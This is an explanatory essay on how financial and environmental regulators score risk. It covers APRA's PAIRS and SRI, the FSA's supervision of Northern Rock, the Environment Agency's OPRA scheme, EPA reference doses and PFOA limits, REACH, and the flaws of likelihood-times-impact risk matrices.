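If a supervisor raises the bank's overall score from 1.8 to 2.8, attention increases by a factor of about two and a half. The bank's impact index would have to grow almost sixfold to have the same effect. The result therefore depends heavily on the overall score, which is a matter of opinion. APRA acknowledged that its ratings were "ultimately subjective, albeit determined within a disciplined process", and it had supervisors compare similar firms and review past ratings with hindsight.

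### What the averages hide

A bank with an inherent risk of 3 and a controls score of 1 has a net risk of 2, and so does a bank with an inherent risk of 2 and a controls score of 2. But the first bank relies much more on the people running its controls. If the supervisor misjudged them and the controls should have scored 3, the first bank's net risk is 3.

Averaging also gets the relationship between hazards and controls slightly wrong. A cracked bund matters much more around drums of pesticide than around drums of water. Under PAIRS, though, raising the control score by two points always raises the net risk by one point, however large or small the hazard.

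APRA's averaging has the advantage of limiting how much credit a firm can get for its controls. Even perfect controls only halve the inherent score, so a hazard scored 4 never gets below a net risk of 2. If a regulator instead multiplied the hazard score by the chance of the control failing, an optimistic estimate of that chance could bring the net risk close to zero.

The supervisor then averages again across the categories, which further reduces the effect of a mistake. Suppose the invented bank's liquidity controls do deserve a 3. Its net risk total rises from 1.8 to 2.0. If net risk and capital count equally, its overall score rises to 1.9 and its attention index rises from about 15 to 17. If liquidity instead gets the worst possible scores, 4 for the hazard and 4 for the controls, the overall score is 2.0 and the attention index is 19. The bank is still in the "Upper Medium" band, and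 its score still corresponds to BBB-.

This result is strange because a bank that cannot repay its depositors has to close, however good its mortgages are. A weighted average works well for problems that add up, but is much worse at showing a single problem that is enough to make the firm fail. The supervisor could fix this by giving liquidity a larger weight, but only if it were already worried about liquidity.

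Mistakes about controls may not cancel out across firms either. Black and Baldwin found that supervisors routinely overrated firms' controls, which suggests that many net scores would be too low at the same time.

### How APRA acted on the ratings

A second system turned the ratings into action. As APRA's *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2017) explains, the probability band and the impact band together put each firm in one of four "stances":

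- **Normal.** The firm should be able to keep its promises in any reasonably foreseeable circumstances. APRA reviews it and analyses its data on the usual cycle.
- **Oversight.** The firm is sound for now but has a weakness that could matter in extreme conditions. APRA visits more often, asks for more data and tries to persuade the managers to fix the problem.
- **Mandated Improvement.** The firm's problems may put its customers at risk. APRA demands a plan with deadlines, and can require more capital, limit the firm's growth or insist on new managers.
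- **Restructure.** Failure is close, or the firm cannot or will not put things right. APRA can withdraw its licence, replace its managers or merge it with another firm.

APRA thought it could make the most difference while a firm was in Mandated Improvement. A firm could not stay at that stage indefinitely and had to recover, leave the industry or move to Restructure.

Bands make the dilution worse. The invented bank stays in the same probability band even with the worst possible liquidity scores, so the supervisors' stance towards it does not change. Supervisors still choose the activities within a stance, and a good supervisor would presumably spend a lot of time on the bank's funding, but the rating would give them no extra reason to do so.

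APRA told each firm its own rating and stance but barred it from publishing them, because a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and cause the firm to fail. This is a sensible precaution for a bank, but it also means that outsiders cannot check how failed firms had scored.

### Changing conditions and the direction of travel

In 2020 APRA introduced the Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) model to replace both systems, and it moved firms across between October 2020 and June 2021. In InvestorDaily's *APRA rolls out new risk supervision model*, APRA's chair, Wayne Byres, said that the "level and nature of prudential risks" had evolved, and mentioned cyber security, governance, culture and pay. APRA's *Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model* describes the model as flexible enough to adjust as risks change.

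APRA explains that SRI, unlike PAIRS, has separate categories for cyber risk and for whether a failing firm could be wound up in an orderly way. Under PAIRS, a supervisor worried about hackers could have raised the operational risk score, but that score and its weight also covered every other breakdown in the firm's operations. SRI also sorts firms into tiers by the impact of their failure and assesses the most important ones in more depth, and supervisors can remove sub-categories that do not apply. Five stages of supervision, starting with routine, replaced the four stances.

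APRA also added an overlay for conditions outside the firm, which it can raise or lower for a whole industry. Supervisors built up PAIRS scores firm by firm, so if house prices had begun to fall everywhere, dozens of them would each have had to notice and change their own scores. With the overlay, APRA can make one decision that affects every lender. It still has to decide when to raise the overlay, and a slow build-up of debt is much harder to notice than the pandemic that was under way in 2020.

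Canada's OSFI dealt with change by having its supervisors rate each firm's direction of travel. Suppose two banks both score 1.8, but one scored 1.4 a year ago and is growing fast. APRA's PAIRS would give them the same attention index. APRA kept past scores in a database and could look for trends, but a trend in old scores only shows what supervisors have already noticed. The Canadian rating is a forecast with a timescale, so other people can check later whether it was right.

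### Northern Rock

The British bank Northern Rock was a former building society, a lender owned by its members. Most such lenders rely on savers' deposits, but at the end of 2006 Northern Rock was getting about 40% of its funding by selling bonds backed by its mortgages and another 24% by borrowing from other financial firms. When those markets seized up in August 2007, the bank could not replace the money. Its savers queued to withdraw their deposits from 14 to 17 September, in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. The run stopped when the government guaranteed the deposits.

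The bank's supervisor was the Financial Services Authority (FSA). According to InsureReinsure, its system, ARROW, was a framework for identifying the risks that firms or industries posed to the FSA's objectives. These included market confidence and consumer protection. Like PAIRS, ARROW rated firms by impact and probability. A supervisory team prepared a pack of papers on the firm, which a panel used to decide what needed attention and when to hold the next full review. Between reviews, important firms were supposed to get "close and continuous" supervision, which included updating the assessment whenever something new came up.

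In February 2006, a panel at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) lengthened the time between full reviews of Northern Rock from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The supervisory team had proposed two years, according to Pollock's report on the FSA's audit, *FSA's many failings* (2008). Hector Sants, who was the FSA's chief executive by the time of the run on the bank, told MPs that three years was "inadequate", Accountancy Age reported in *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*.

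The longer interval probably made little difference, though it has become the best-known detail of the case. A two-year interval would have put the next review in February 2008, five months after the run. Only a yearly review would have come in time, and the auditors later recommended yearly reviews for all high-impact firms.

The papers given to the panel mattered more. They met the FSA's requirements, which did not include any "developed financial analysis", so the team provided none. The auditors thought such an analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, thin profit margins and reliance on wholesale markets, especially if it had compared the bank with similar ones. The panel picked out a handful of issues for close supervision. *The CFO* notes that one of them was the coming retirement of the bank's finance director.

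The FSA's internal auditors published a summary of their review in March 2008. The press release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* lists four failings:

1. The supervisors did not engage enough with the bank. In particular, they did not press its managers on how changing markets could hurt its business model.
2. The supervisors' own managers did not properly check the quality and intensity of their work.
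3. Too few people were supervising the bank.
4. The FSA did not make sure that its supervisors used all the information it had about risks.

### A sound method badly applied

The FSA's director of internal audit, Rosemary Hilary, said that the review supported the risk-based approach and that the problem was mainly "the manner in which it has been applied". The auditors found plenty of evidence that it had been applied badly. Until February 2007, the teams in charge of Northern Rock mostly supervised insurers. Three heads of department were responsible for the bank in turn, none of whom met its senior managers.

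Moore (2008) reported in *The blame game* that supervisors held only eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. Seven were in 2007, including five on a single day, while the five largest retail banks averaged 43 over the same months of that year. The auditors found agendas for five meetings, but a typed record of only part of one. The team did not seem to know that close and continuous supervision meant reassessing the bank's risks. The bank's business became riskier in 2006 and 2007, but the team recorded none of this in the FSA's database, where it might have prompted a senior colleague to ask questions.

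The FSA classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm, so its size does not explain the neglect. It was the only such firm without a programme for reducing its risks. The auditors compared its supervision with that of five other firms and put it at the extreme end. Since the FSA used the same framework for all of them, the comparison is good evidence that the framework allowed much better supervision than Northern Rock got.

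### A method that left the hazard out

The first evidence against the method is that the panel papers left out the financial analysis and no rule required it. The system also had no triggers to force a new assessment when the bank's circumstances changed. These are faults in the system's design, because a more diligent team could have followed every instruction without correcting them.

Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman after the run on Northern Rock, said in evidence for the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) that the FSA had checked banks' structures, processes and reporting lines, but had explicitly held that questioning their overall strategy was not its job. Northern Rock's hazard was its strategy, so the FSA could have found every reporting line in order and still missed it.

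Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, also failed in the crisis. RBS's former chairman said that the FSA had supervised his bank in a "close and continuous" way, and Turner called the supervision of HBOS "a competent execution of a style of regulation" that was mistaken. If he was right, carrying out that style of regulation competently was not enough to prevent failure. But Turner thought that both banks had failed because of an entirely different problem from Northern Rock's, so they are only indirect evidence about Northern Rock.

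Turner quoted one of the FSA's directors, who admitted that they had "made a complete hash" of Northern Rock but said that perfect supervision within the same structure would have made almost no difference to the crisis. That claim is about the whole financial crisis, and better supervision might have saved one bank without preventing the crisis. The FSA's board addressed Northern Rock more directly when it said that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome there. This conclusion suited the board, but it is hard to reconcile with the board's confidence in the method. If good supervision under ARROW could well have ended with the same queues outside the branches, the problem went beyond how staff had applied it.

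Each explanation seems right about a different stage. The design of ARROW explains why the panel of February 2006 had so little information. Poor work mostly explains the 18 months of neglect that followed, since the FSA's own procedures called for a new assessment as the bank grew.

A new assessment might still not have produced a high score. Supervisors could easily see that the bank relied on wholesale funding, but they had little basis for estimating how likely so many of its lenders were to stop lending at once. They also believed they had a strong control. Pollock reports that the FSA assumed the Bank of England would always stop a bank from running out of cash in a crisis. In PAIRS, this would be an inherent risk of 3 or 4 with a control score close to 1, and the average would look moderate. PAIRS did at least have separate categories for liquidity and strategy, so an Australian supervisor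 would have had to record something about both.

A supervisor who had given the bank a high score would have faced the hostility that the heads of the FSA and the Bank of England described to Parliament. The Governor added that the FSA could not have proved that the banks' risks would end badly. The committee replied that an independent regulator does not need politicians' permission to be unpopular. It also recommended giving supervisors some automatic tools, so that they could slow lending in a boom without first winning this argument.

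A direction-of-travel rating might have helped, depending on what the supervisor based it on. Northern Rock's growth in 2006 depended even more on market funding than its existing business did, and savers' deposits provided only about 12% of the new money. Anyone watching that figure would have marked the risk as rising. But market prices suggested that risk was falling. The cost of insuring against a bank's default, averaged across banks, kept falling until about June 2007, when it was close to a record low.

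## How environmental regulators score sites and substances

Environmental regulators score both sites and substances. The score for a site, such as a factory or a landfill, helps the regulator decide how often to inspect it. For a substance, scientists look for a dose that does no harm, and the result applies wherever the substance is found. Site scores depend on this research, because nobody can rate a discharge as dangerous without knowing roughly how much of the substance it takes to hurt people or fish.

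### The OPRA scheme

OPRA (Operator and Pollution Risk Appraisal, later Operational Risk Appraisal) was the Environment Agency's scoring scheme for industrial and waste sites in England and Wales. In the late 1990s, inspectors scored each site from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of its management and seven of its hazards. After a relaunch in 2003, the operator filled in a spreadsheet and the inspector then reviewed it, according to edie's *Turning risk into reward*.

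The Environment Agency's *Environmental Permitting Regulations Operational Risk Appraisal (Opra for EPR) version 3.91* (2017), the last version, sorted permits into three tiers. Operators of the simplest activities only had to register, and those in the middle tier paid fixed charges for their permits. The most complicated sites, in tier 3, had a full profile with five "attributes". Each attribute was given a band from A (lowest risk) to E, except the last, whose bands ran to F.

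Suppose the owner of the pesticide warehouse starts to manufacture pesticide beside the river. The factory's profile might look like this, with invented bands:

| Attribute | What it covered | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Type of process, hazardous materials on site, work needed to regulate it | D |
| Emissions and inputs | Permitted releases to air, water and land; waste coming in and going out | C |
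| Location | Distance to homes, nature reserves, rivers and groundwater; flood plains | D |
| Operator performance | Management systems and past enforcement action | B |
| Compliance rating | Breaches of the permit over a calendar year | A |

In the data that the Environment Agency (2019) published, a site's total risk was the sum of its scores for five attributes, including location. Because the scores were added, moving a factory to a desert would lower its total only by the points for location, even though the risk would almost disappear.

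The Environment Agency's *Opra for EPR version 3.91 Annex A* (2017) explains how operators worked out each band. For emissions, a spreadsheet turned the largest quantities that the permit allowed into an index. Each band covered a tenfold range, so sites with indexes of 100 and 999 were both in band C. For location, the operator of any site within 10 metres of a river had to enter the river's sensitivity, even if the site's drains were completely sealed. In 2017 the Agency still used river quality data from 2009 for this, because OPRA had kept the old way of classifying rivers after the official one changed.

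Complexity partly measured danger and partly the Agency's own workload. If a site carried out more than six activities, the seventh and later ones each dropped by one band. Activities on one site share a management system, which saves inspectors time, but the seventh is presumably no less likely to cause an accident than the sixth. The reduction therefore makes sense for setting fees, but it makes the total harder to read as an estimate of risk.

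### Bands, visits and bills

A site in band A needed little "regulatory effort" (the Agency's term for permitting work, visits, data checks and audits), while a site in band E or F needed a lot. The Agency used the first four attributes to set the permit application charge and all five to set the annual charge.

The compliance rating worked like penalty points on a driving licence. As the Environment Agency's *Compliance ratings waste and installations* sets out, a breach in the most serious category cost 60 points, a serious one 31, a less serious one 4 and a minor one 0.1. The total for the year decided the band:

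| Band | Points in the year | Change to the annual charge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5% discount |
| B | 0.1–10 | None |
| C | 10.1–30 | 10% increase |
| D | 30.1–60 | 25% increase |
| E | 60.1–149.9 | 50% increase |
| F | 150 or more | 200% increase |

One spill of the worst kind would put the invented factory in band D, as would a single 31-point breach or fifteen 4-point breaches. Even two of the worst spills in one year would leave it in band E. The penalty also came late, because the 2017 rules used breaches recorded in 2014 to set the bands and charges for 2016, by which time the factory could have had new managers.

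### Whether the scores matched the incidents

The Policy Studies Institute, a research body, evaluated the early version of OPRA in the Environment Agency's *Environmental Management Systems & Operator Performance at Sites Regulated under Integrated Pollution Control* (2003). Inspectors had marked each site on five aspects of its procedures, such as record-keeping, maintenance and training, and separately on its incidents, complaints and breaches. The marks for procedures correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.57, but with the mark for incidents at only 0.23 to 0.28. A correlation of 0.25 means one mark accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, so an inspector could infer very little about a factory's spills from its excellent records.

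The evaluators also compared sites with and without a certified environmental management system. Certified sites got better marks for procedures, but their marks for incidents were almost the same as other sites', and there was no evidence that they faced enforcement action less often. Sites with the more common certificate, ISO 14001, were no more hazardous than uncertified ones, so it seems unlikely that good management was offsetting a higher risk. The evaluators concluded that inspecting certified sites less often was unlikely to target the Agency's resources any better. The enforcement result came from only 55 sites, but the incident result came from more than 700.

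The evaluators also looked at about 400 sites that inspectors had scored more than once, on average 18 months apart. The score had not changed at 39.4% of them. Apart from this large spike at zero, the changes in score were normally distributed, and the evaluators suspected that inspectors were not updating scores as often as they should, although some factories do stay the same for 18 months.

Nobody established whether the scheme reduced pollution. In *Investigating the effectiveness of compliance assessment activities*, an internal study for the Agency, Blackmore and Yearsley (2005) found only qualitative evidence that risk-based inspection worked, and asked for quantitative research linking such inspection to the state of the environment. *Better environmental regulation* (2009) still listed reliable and responsive risk assessment among the Agency's challenges.

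### What replaced OPRA

In 2018 the Environment Agency replaced OPRA with a new charging scheme. The baseline charge now depends on the nature and scale of the activity, and location affects charges only when an operator applies for a permit. The Agency's *Permit Compliance* proposed keeping the compliance bands as an "interim measure" until the Agency had a new approach.

The interim measure was still in place in May 2026, when the Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog over public bodies, published *A Review of Environment Agency Inspections in the Waste Operations and Installations* (2026). The Agency had reported for over a decade that 97% of sites were compliant, meaning in bands A to C. But it had not inspected 29% of sites in 2022, and it recorded them all in band A, which also brings a discount. It counted band C as compliant, although its guidance says sites in that band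 must improve to comply. The reviewers thought the Agency could be confident about only 64% of sites.

Even that may be too high. The reviewers read the reports on 300 band A sites, each visited once in 2022, and judged that 26% of the inspections gave little or no assurance that the site was complying. The average inspector completed about one site visit and one desk-based inspection a month.

A site that nobody visits gets a good band, and because the Agency uses past bands to plan inspections, that band becomes a reason not to visit. Leaving unvisited sites without a band would be more accurate than giving them an A. The reviewers' data stop in 2022. The Agency has since strengthened its checks on inspectors' reports and revised its system for choosing sites, which now gives each permit environmental, social and economic risk scores. It is too early to know how well this works.

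### Emissions that did not count

OPRA also left out some emissions. An operator had to enter an emission only if the permit set a limit for it and the quantity exceeded the Agency's published threshold. A substance that no regulator had yet assessed would not have affected a factory's emissions band. The accuracy of a site score is therefore limited by the list of substances it uses, which somebody has to assess one at a time.

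### Four steps from a substance to a risk

Most regulators still follow a model from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government. The Council wanted officials to keep the scientific assessment of a risk distinct from the political decision about what to do. It divided the assessment into four steps, illustrated below for the pesticide with invented numbers.

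1. **Hazard identification** establishes whether the substance can cause harm, and of what kind. Rats that eat the pesticide develop liver damage.
2. **Dose-response assessment** establishes how the harm varies with the dose. Researchers give groups of rats 0, 5, 20 or 80 milligrams a day for each kilogram of body weight. They find liver damage at 20 and 80, but none at 5.
3. **Exposure assessment** estimates how much people actually take in. The town's tap water contains 0.2 milligrams per litre. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres a day takes in 0.4 milligrams, or about 0.0057 milligrams per kilogram.
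4. **Risk characterisation** combines the second and third steps and describes the uncertainty. The townspeople's dose is nearly 900 times lower than the dose that left the rats unharmed.

The townspeople may be more sensitive than the rats that were tested, especially babies, pregnant women and people who already have liver disease, so the reassuring result of the fourth step may understate their risk.

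### Working out a reference dose

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with this by calculating a reference dose, an estimate of how much of a substance people can take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. EPA usually starts with the highest dose at which researchers saw no harmful effect, which for the pesticide is 5 milligrams per kilogram per day, and divides it by uncertainty factors.

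The first factor is 10, in case people are more sensitive than rats. The second is another 10, because some people are more sensitive than others.

5 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.05 milligrams per kilogram per day

The townspeople take in 0.0057, about a ninth of this limit, so the water passes. If nobody has tested the pesticide on pregnant animals, EPA can apply another factor for the missing study, often also 10.

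0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005 milligrams per kilogram per day

The townspeople's exposure is now 14% above the reference dose, although the water and the rat data haven't changed. If the manufacturer pays for the missing study and it finds nothing of concern, the regulator removes the factor and the exposure is within the reference dose again. This gives the manufacturer a sensible incentive to fund the study, which it can usually arrange more easily than the town can.

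The factors are rounded conventions. Someone who takes in twice the reference dose may well be fine, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many such people would fall ill. The starting dose also depends on which doses the researchers happened to choose. If they had tested 15 milligrams instead of 5 and seen no damage, the reference dose would have been three times higher. A small study can also raise the reference dose, because ten rats may not be enough to reveal damage that occurs in one rat in 20. EPA now often fits a curve to all the results instead, which reduces this problem.

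The factor for missing data makes a bigger assumption, that the missing study would not have lowered the number more than tenfold. Usually nobody can check this until someone does the study. A 2002 EPA review advised against calculating a reference dose if the factors multiply to more than 3,000, a point beyond which the factors would determine the number almost entirely.

### REACH and control by hazard

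Under a purely risk-based system, a substance no one has data on can stay on sale because no one can show that it is dangerous. The EU tried to reverse this with REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, in force since 2007. Before then, about 100,000 older chemicals could stay on the European market without new tests unless officials found grounds for concern.

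REACH requires a company to register a substance, and supply the data itself, before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year. The larger the quantity, the more test data the company has to provide. Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, on the assumption that people are likely to encounter more of a chemical if companies make more of it.

Officials can put a substance on a list of "substances of very high concern" because of its properties alone, without estimating how much of it people take in. These properties include causing cancer, damaging genes and harming reproduction. A substance can also qualify, without any evidence that it is poisonous, if it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, meaning that it breaks down very slowly and builds up in living things.

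Listing a substance immediately creates some duties, such as telling customers that a product contains it. Officials can later move the substance to a second list, and companies then need permission to keep using it. Officials consider exposure and economic benefits at that stage. They also have a separate power to restrict substances, for which they must normally show an unacceptable risk. REACH is therefore hazard-based mainly in how officials choose substances for attention.

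### Hazard or risk

The case for hazard-based control is strongest when no one can estimate exposure well or undo it. A chemical in thousands of products reaches people through food, dust, water and clothing, and estimates of total exposure will always lag years behind the products. If the chemical also persists, each year's releases add to the last, so a regulator who waits for a good estimate may find that the exposure is permanent. A laboratory can measure persistence much sooner than doctors can find a disease that takes 30 years to appear. This practical argument about persistence does not depend on the precautionary principle, which defenders of hazard-based control often cite.

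The best argument for risk-based control is that harm depends heavily on dose. Chlorine is poisonous enough that armies have used it as a weapon, but waterworks add small amounts of it to drinking water, where it prevents far more disease than it causes. A regulator who looked only at the hazard would have to treat these two uses alike. Hazard lists are also little help in deciding what to deal with first, because a carcinogen sealed inside a machine gets the same label as one in a children's toy.

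Banning a hazard may also lead companies to switch to something worse, or to something that nobody has studied. In El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026), the campaigner Carlos de Prada argues that when regulators restrict one chemical, a similar and less studied one can take its place. He still wants stricter control, with faster action and more attention to combined exposures. He says that Europe can take more than ten years to restrict a substance after first identifying it as dangerous.

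When a substance breaks down in days and has a few known uses, exposure is fairly easy to estimate, so a risk-based limit wastes less. But the exposure estimate is the weakest part of the calculation for a substance that lasts for centuries, and persistence is a better guide.

### The abandoned revision of REACH

The European Commission announced a full revision of REACH in 2020. According to El HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra la reforma de los químicos peligrosos*, the revision would have let officials regulate whole groups of chemicals at once and consider combined exposure to several chemicals. Group restrictions would solve much of the substitution problem, because the replacement for a restricted chemical is often in the same group.

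The Commission's internal quality-control board rejected a draft revision of REACH in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission plans instead to amend the regulation's technical annexes, which it can do without Parliament. Those amendments could still require more test data for chemicals made in small quantities, but compulsory registration of polymers, the long molecules in plastics, appears to have been dropped.

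Some expected supporters of the REACH revision had stopped wanting it. Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul* reports that the industry lobby Cefic pressed the Commission not to reopen the law, and that a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth also saw a serious risk that politicians would dismantle it. REACH remains fully in force. In June 2026, the Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to simplify the separate rules on classifying and labelling chemicals, according to EUbusiness' *EU reaches deal to simplify rules for the chemicals sector* (2026).

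### PFAS and a number that moved

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that companies use in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon–fluorine bonds are so strong that many of them hardly break down at all. One of the best studied is PFOA, which stays in human blood for years. EPA's official values for PFOA in drinking water have changed as follows, in parts per trillion (one part per trillion is a billionth of a gram per litre):

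| Year | Value | Legal force | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70, for PFOA and the related PFOS combined | Advice | Effects on young mice |
| 2022 | 0.004 | Interim advice | Weaker response to vaccines in children |
| 2024 | 4 | Enforceable from 2029 | What laboratories can reliably measure |
| 2026 | 4, with a proposed option to comply by 2031 | Limit in force, extension proposed | Time for water systems to adapt |

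The value of 70 came from a calculation like the one for the pesticide. In the key study, pregnant mice received 1 milligram per kilogram a day, and their pups had delayed bone growth and early puberty. People excrete PFOA much more slowly than mice, so EPA estimated that a human dose of 5,300 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram a day would have the same effect. It then divided that dose by 300, the product of 10 for human variation, 3 for remaining differences between mice and people, and 10 because even the lowest dose tested had caused harm. After rounding, this gave a reference dose of 20 nanograms per kilogram a day.

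To turn this into a concentration, EPA assumed that a nursing mother drinks about 0.054 litres of water per kilogram of body weight a day, and allowed only a fifth of her PFOA to come from water. That gives 20 × 0.2 ÷ 0.054, or about 74, which EPA rounded to 70. Many researchers thought this far too high, according to Crystal Quest's *EPA PFAS Drinking Water Regulations* (2026), though the company sells water filters.

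In June 2022 EPA began basing its reference dose for PFOA on studies of children instead of mice. Studies in the Faroe Islands had found that children with more PFOA in their blood produced fewer antibodies after vaccination, so EPA cut the reference dose from 20 nanograms to 0.0015, a factor of about 13,000. The advisory value for water fell from 70 parts per trillion to 0.004, about a thousand times lower than laboratories could reliably measure, so a waterworks whose tests found no PFOA could still be above it.

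The first of the Faroese studies dated from 2012, so some of the evidence was available when EPA chose to rely on the mouse data. The uncertainty factor of 300 included nothing for missing studies, which implies that EPA thought the existing data broadly complete. In its final assessment of 2024, EPA raised the reference dose to 0.03 nanograms, 20 times the interim value. That is still about 670 times lower than the 2016 figure, a change more than twice as large as the 300-fold margin EPA had allowed for all uncertainty.

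In April 2024, EPA adopted a limit of 4 parts per trillion for PFOA in drinking water. Farella Braun + Martel's *EPA Announces It Will Keep Drinking Water Limits for PFOA and PFOS* explains that US law distinguishes enforceable limits from unenforceable health goals. The health goal for PFOA is zero, because EPA considers it a likely cause of cancer and assumes that no dose of such a substance is entirely safe. The limit must also be one that waterworks can achieve and laboratories can verify, so it does not mean that EPA considered PFOA a thousand times safer than it had in 2022.

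On 18 May 2026 EPA proposed to keep its limits for PFOA and PFOS but let water systems ask for two more years to comply, moving their deadline from April 2029 to April 2031 (EPA, *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels*, 2026). A second proposal would withdraw the 2024 limits for several other PFAS (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*, 2026). One of them is GenX, which manufacturers adopted to replace PFOA. The public could comment on both proposals until 20 July, and Mondaq (2026) reports that EPA intends to finalize them this year.

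### What the registers held in the meantime

PFOA was on several official lists long before it had an enforceable limit. The US inventory of chemicals on the market included it, but that inventory records which chemicals exist, and Congress let those already on sale in the 1970s stay on the market without new tests. The Toxics Release Inventory, the register of factory emissions, did not include PFOA for more than 30 years. Factories first had to report their PFOA emissions for 2020, after Congress passed a law adding it to the register.

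EU officials added PFOA to their list of substances of very high concern in June 2013, three years before EPA set its drinking water advisory level of 70 parts per trillion. They listed it because it is toxic, persists in the environment and accumulates in living things, and they didn't need to settle on a safe dose first. But the EU restriction on making and selling PFOA took effect only in July 2020, so its use continued for seven years after the listing.

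EPA's national data on PFOA in drinking water were misleading at low concentrations. Between 2013 and 2015, EPA had the larger US water systems test for PFOA, but laboratories reported only results of 20 parts per trillion or more. The national results would have listed a town with 15 parts per trillion in its water as having no PFOA detected. That concentration is nearly four times the limit EPA adopted in 2024.

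## What multiplying likelihood by impact can and cannot show

A risk score can mislead even when every measurement behind it is right, because of how it is calculated. Many registers and scoring systems multiply likelihood by impact. If both are real quantities, the product is the expected loss, or the average loss per year over a very long period. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing £10,000 is an expected loss of £100 a year. But assessors often multiply the numbers assigned to a likelihood band and an impact band instead, and that product is much harder to interpret.

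### Band numbers and quantities

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain the difficulty with multiplying scores. Weight and probability are on ratio scales, where 4 is twice as much as 2, so it makes sense to multiply them. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. The runner who came fourth did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner who came second.

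Likelihood bands numbered 1 to 5 are ordinal. Krisper points out that people would hesitate to multiply "high" by "moderate" but will multiply 3 by 2 once the words have numbers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands defined only by words such as "frequent" and "remote", so the number may not represent any quantity. An article on the website of the publisher Wolters Kluwer gives an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, in which a "remote" and "hazardous" event scores twice as high as an "improbable" and "major" one, although nothing in the definitions of those words supports calling it twice as risky.

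APRA avoided part of this problem by checking its probability index against records of defaults.

### A ranking that comes out backwards

Take two risks with exactly known likelihoods and losses:

| | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Likelihood band | Impact band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1% | £10,000 | £100 | 2 (0.5–2%) | 4 (£5,000–50,000) | 8 |
| Risk B | 5% | £1,000 | £50 | 3 (2–10%) | 3 (£500–5,000) | 9 |

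A's expected loss is twice B's, but B gets the higher score. Going from impact band 3 to 4 multiplies the typical loss by ten but the score by only 1.33. Going from likelihood band 2 to 3 multiplies the typical likelihood by four or five and the score by 1.5. The score therefore rises more for the smaller change.

The numbering is also arbitrary. If the regulator numbered the impact bands 1, 2, 3, 5 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, the bands would stay in the same order, but A would score 10 and rank above B. Some organisations number their bands in reverse, so that 1 is the most serious. With five bands on each axis, A would then be 4 × 2 and B would be 3 × 3. The scores are still 8 and 9, but the lower score is now the more serious, so A comes first. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, who found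 that 5 of 30 oil and gas industry papers used descending numbers and the rest used ascending ones.

Krisper repeats an example from Tony Cox and colleagues in which a US military standard ranks two risks in the wrong order. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent", but the standard would class an ounce as negligible, so it rates the first leak as medium and the second as high. Yet over a week the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

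Better numbering helps only partly. Expected losses can range from £25 to £1,000 for risks in A's cell and from £10 to £500 for those in B's. Because these ranges overlap, any fixed ranking of the two cells will be wrong for some pairs of risks.

### Cox's results

Cox, a risk analyst, published the best-known critique of risk matrices in 2008. He used the term "range compression" for giving very different risks the same rating. This can happen in A's cell, where one expected loss may be 40 times another. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that someone who knows only that two risks have the same rating can do no better than choose between them at random.

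Cox then worked out what a matrix could get right. His first condition, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A matrix cannot meet this condition if a red cell shares an edge with a green one. Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the two cells meet at an impact of 0.5. A green risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.49 has a product of 0.44, while a red one with a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.51 has a product of only 0.31. The matrix therefore needs a third colour between red and green.

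He added two more conditions. A small rise in likelihood and impact should not take a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes. Only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 or 4×4 matrix satisfies all three conditions. In that scheme, the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell (or the four top right cells in a 4×4 matrix) is red, and everything else is yellow.

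A barely possible catastrophe is therefore always green. Many risk managers would object, and they may have good reason, because Cox's impact scale stops at 1 while the top band of a real matrix often has no upper limit. Thomas and his colleagues found that most of the oil industry papers did not colour their matrices consistently, and in some, red cells were less risky than yellow ones.

Cox's most alarming result is that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe events are the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example. It is a 2×2 matrix in which a risk is high if both frequency and severity are high, low if both are low, and otherwise medium. The risks all lie on a line:

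frequency = z − severity

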